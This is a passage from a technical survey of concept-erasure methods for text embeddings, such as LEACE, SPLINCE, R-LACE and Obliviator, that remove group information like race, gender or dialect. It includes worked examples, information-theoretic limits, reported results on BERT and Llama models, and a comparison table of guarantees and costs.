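The protected model's summaries also revealed race. An attacker given these summaries predicted race correctly 29.9% of the time, compared with 30.6% for the original model's summaries. An attacker trained on the human-written summaries was right 29.8% of the time, so the clues are part of what clinicians write. A hospital that shared both the protected vector and the summary would reveal more about race through the summary than through the vector.

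### Removing directions from a finished vector

Projection methods leave the encoder's weights unchanged and edit its output. In each round, the repeated null-space projection described earlier replaces each vector Z with

Z − (*w*·Z / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

where *w* holds the weights of that round's linear group classifier, so the classifier's score becomes zero for every text. In the experiment with three discriminators, the method lowered the attacker's accuracy far more than adversarial training did, but sentiment accuracy fell by three points and the decisions stayed less fair. Yin and colleagues found a much larger loss with RoBERTa, from 77.9% to 64.7% on sentiment. It also offers no guarantee against a linear classifier that it did not train.

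R-LACE chooses the directions through a minimax game instead:

max (projection P) min (linear classifier *w*) [ cross-entropy of predicting G from *w*·PZ ]

In R-LACE, the classifier is the discriminator, and the projection P replaces the encoder. A projection either keeps a direction or removes it, so the method allows partial removal during training to make gradient steps possible. At the ideal solution, no linear classifier does better than guessing, provided that P may remove enough directions. In Yin and colleagues' experiments with BERT, R-LACE reduced the gap on sentiment from 24.3 points to 14.0 but lowered accuracy by 3.2 points. On occupation, it hardly changed the gap or accuracy.

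### Why equal averages defeat linear classifiers

LEACE does not need an adversarial game, because a simple condition determines whether a linear classifier can use Z to predict the group. As shown earlier, if both groups have the same average vector, no linear classifier can achieve a lower cross-entropy loss than one that ignores Z. The converse also holds.

Let π be the share of southern texts, and let *d* be the southern average vector minus the northern one. Start with a classifier that gives every text the probability π of being southern. Then add *t* × (*d*·Z) to its score, where *t* is a small positive number. Cross-entropy changes with the score at a rate equal to the predicted probability minus the correct label, so at *t* = 0 the average loss changes at the rate

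average of (π − label) × (*d*·Z) = −π(1 − π) × ‖*d*‖²

This is negative unless *d* is zero. If the averages differ at all, a small enough *t* therefore gives a lower loss than guessing. Equal averages are exactly what prevents a linear classifier from improving on a guess. (The result concerns the loss, not accuracy.)

Many transformations make the group averages equal, and LEACE uses the one that changes the vectors least. As Holstege and colleagues describe it, the formula first rescales the vectors so that their numbers are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It then removes the directions in which the averages differ and reverses the rescaling.

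For example, suppose Z consists of two numbers and the two regions are equally common. The first number averages −1 in the North and 1 in the South, and the second averages 0 in both. Across all texts, their variances are 3 and 1 and their covariance is 1. Setting the first number to zero would equalise the averages and move the vectors by a mean squared distance of 3. LEACE instead replaces the first number with its best linear prediction from the second, which here is the second number itself. This also equalises the averages, but the mean squared distance is only 2.

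The calculation requires group labels, but the resulting formula works on new texts without them. The group averages are exactly equal only on the data used for the calculation. The guarantee does not cover nonlinear attackers, as the earlier face-recognition test showed.

Liu and colleagues tried a related method on their last-token vectors, removing a few principal components, the directions in which the vectors vary most. The linear attacker fell to 20.5% and the neural one to 21.2%. They describe the second figure as above chance, but the difference is within the margin of error.

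### Keeping what the task needs

SPLINCE, the method of Holstege and colleagues, keeps LEACE's requirement that the covariance between the vectors and the group be zero, and adds the requirement that the covariance between the vectors and the task label stay unchanged. In the example, suppose the first number's covariance with the task label is twice the second's. LEACE turns (*a*, *b*) into (*b*, *b*), which makes the two covariances equal. SPLINCE gives (2*b*, *b*), which preserves both covariances but moves the vectors by a mean squared distance of 3.

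Both results contain only the number *b*, so a retrained linear classifier can use the same information after either method. The choice of method matters when the output layer stays fixed, as it usually does in a large language model, because that layer was trained on numbers on the original scale.

They tested this on Llama models with unfinished sentences such as "the plumber wanted that". Each profession had a stereotype score for its association with men and a factual score for words that are male or female by definition, such as "waiter" and "waitress". The table shows how much one extra point on each score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she":

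| Model and method | Stereotype score | Factual score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, original | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| Llama 2 7B, LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| Llama 2 7B, SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| Llama 3 8B, LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| Llama 3 8B, SPLINCE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

A value of 1 would mean no influence. Both methods removed most of the stereotype. SPLINCE kept more of the factual link, although it strengthened the link in one model and weakened it in the other. SPLINCE needs task labels, cannot work when task and group information lie in the same directions, and sometimes failed in a model's middle layers.

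### Penalising the distance between groups

A developer can also train the encoder to bring the groups together without a discriminator. The simplest way is to add the squared distance between the groups' average vectors to the encoder's loss. The linear guarantee applies if this penalty reaches zero, but the other losses can keep it above zero. Liu and colleagues tried a similar penalty on the covariance between the last token's vector and race, and race became easier to recover than with no removal.

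Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, use a measure that also responds to nonlinear differences, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). It relies on a kernel, a function that scores how similar two vectors are. With *n* texts, the usual estimate is

HSIC = trace(KHLH) / *n*²

where K holds the similarity of every pair of vectors, L holds the similarity of their group labels, and H subtracts averages. For two equally common groups labelled 1 and −1, with the product of two labels as their similarity, this equals half the difference between the average similarity within groups and the average similarity across them.

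In the earlier example, Z is two numbers that are equal in northern texts, (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and different in southern ones, (1, −1) or (−1, 1). If similarity is the ordinary product of two vectors, the average similarity is zero both within and across regions. HSIC is therefore also zero, and a linear discriminator cannot distinguish the regions either. With a Gaussian kernel, exp(−distance²/8), the average is 0.684 within regions (counting each text's similarity to itself) and 0.607 across them. This makes HSIC 0.039, which the encoder can be trained to reduce.

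With a Gaussian kernel, HSIC is zero only if Z and the group are independent, in which case no attacker can learn anything about the group from Z. This guarantee holds only if HSIC is exactly zero on the true distribution. An estimate from a finite sample can miss very irregular patterns, and Akbari and colleagues explicitly assume that any dependence is smooth.

### How much can perfect removal keep?

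*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an upper limit on the information that can survive when no attacker of any kind can detect the group. It assumes that the original vector X has finitely many possible values and that no value occurs in both groups, so X always identifies the group. If Z is computed from X and reveals nothing about G, then

I(Z;X) = I(Z;X|G) ≤ H(X|G)

Because X determines the group G, the information Z contains about X equals the information it contains about G, which is zero, plus the information it contains about X once G is known. The second term cannot exceed H(X|G), the uncertainty about X within a group.

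Suppose there are four northern vectors and four southern ones, all equally common. X then carries three bits of information, and an encoder can keep at most two without leaking anything about the group. It can reach this limit by pairing each northern vector with a southern one and giving both the same output. An encoder that keeps 2.5 bits must leak at least half a bit about the group.

An encoder may need randomness to reach the limit. In one example, half the texts are northern, with two equally common vectors, and half are southern, with three. The output hides the region only if each value is equally likely in both regions. No combination of thirds adds up to a half, so an encoder without randomness must give all five vectors the same output, which loses all the information in them. A randomized encoder can instead output one of the six possible pairs of a northern and a southern vector,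 chosen with equal probability from the pairs that include the text's own vector. Every pair is then equally likely in both regions, and Z keeps the full 1.29 bits that the limit allows.

The limit concerns the amount of information, not its usefulness. In the first example, pairing northern praise with southern complaints also keeps two bits, but it ruins a sentiment classifier. A text encoder also keeps producing new vectors, so a removal function has to work on vectors outside the data used to construct it.

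### The cost of nonlinear removal

Obliviator removes group information from finished vectors over several rounds of two steps each. First, a network learns to lower the HSIC between its output and the group while keeping its output's HSIC high with the original vectors and any available task labels. Second, a matrix calculation finds functions of the output that depend strongly on the information to be kept and have zero covariance with the group. The values of these functions become the input for the next round.

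Akbari and colleagues contrast this with earlier kernel methods, which transform the vectors nonlinearly and then apply linear removal. An attacker who adds another nonlinear step can still succeed against those methods.

They measured leakage after every round with several nonlinear attackers and reported the result from the most accurate one. On vectors from a fine-tuned BERT, the best earlier method left the attacker 12 points above chance for dialect in the mention task, 13 for dialect in the sentiment task and 14 for gender in biographies. Obliviator brought all three close to chance. The comparison included the Adversarial Scrubber, which had left only 8.2 points of leakage for dialect in its own sentiment experiment, so it did less well in an independent test with stronger attackers.

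Removing dialect information hardly reduced sentiment and mention accuracy when the method used task labels. Accuracy fell more noticeably without task labels, on vectors from a BERT that had not been fine-tuned, because the method then preserves everything in the original vectors without prioritizing what the task needs. Accuracy also fell more when the researchers made dialect and sentiment more strongly correlated in the data.

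The loss of accuracy also depended on the encoder. It was similar for GPT-2's and BERT's vectors and smaller for Llama's. With vectors from a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and task labels, removing gender from the biographies reduced occupation accuracy only mildly. Akbari and colleagues infer that the loss reflects how a model mixes gender with occupation, not necessarily a link in the real world. But even a better encoder cannot eliminate the loss entirely if women and men in the data have different occupations, because equal prediction rates still impose a minimum error.

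### Guarantees and costs compared

Methods that edit finished vectors protect people only when their texts are shared as edited vectors. Someone who downloads the encoder can bypass the edit by fine-tuning the encoder on text. An organisation that keeps its encoder private and shares only vectors can use these methods without repeating pre-training.

| Method | Guarantee | Labels needed | Cost | Use during pre-training |
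|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several discriminators with an overlap penalty | None in practice | Group | Extra discriminators and one more weight to tune | Possible alongside masked-word training |
| Adversarial Scrubber | Only under idealised conditions | Group and task | Up to 3.5 points of accuracy in the tweet tests | Possible, but only the scrubber's output is protected |
| MABR | None | Task | 0.5 to 1.6 points of accuracy | Would need another signal, such as wrong masked-word predictions |
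| Deleting group words | None | None, only a word list | Loses whatever the words meant | Easy, but the encoder never learns those words |
| Repeated null-space projection | None beyond the classifiers it trains | Group | 1.2 to 13.2 points of accuracy | Afterwards, on finished vectors |
| R-LACE | All linear attackers, at the ideal solution | Group | 0.1 to 3.2 points of accuracy | Afterwards |
| LEACE | All linear attackers, in terms of loss | Group | One calculation, plus task information in the removed directions | Afterwards |
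| SPLINCE | Same as LEACE | Group and task | Can move vectors further than LEACE | Afterwards, once the task is known |
| Penalty on group averages | All linear attackers, if it reaches zero | Group | One extra loss | Possible alongside masked-word training |
| Obliviator | All attackers, if HSIC is exactly zero | Group, and preferably task | Several rounds of training, and more lost accuracy without task labels | Afterwards |
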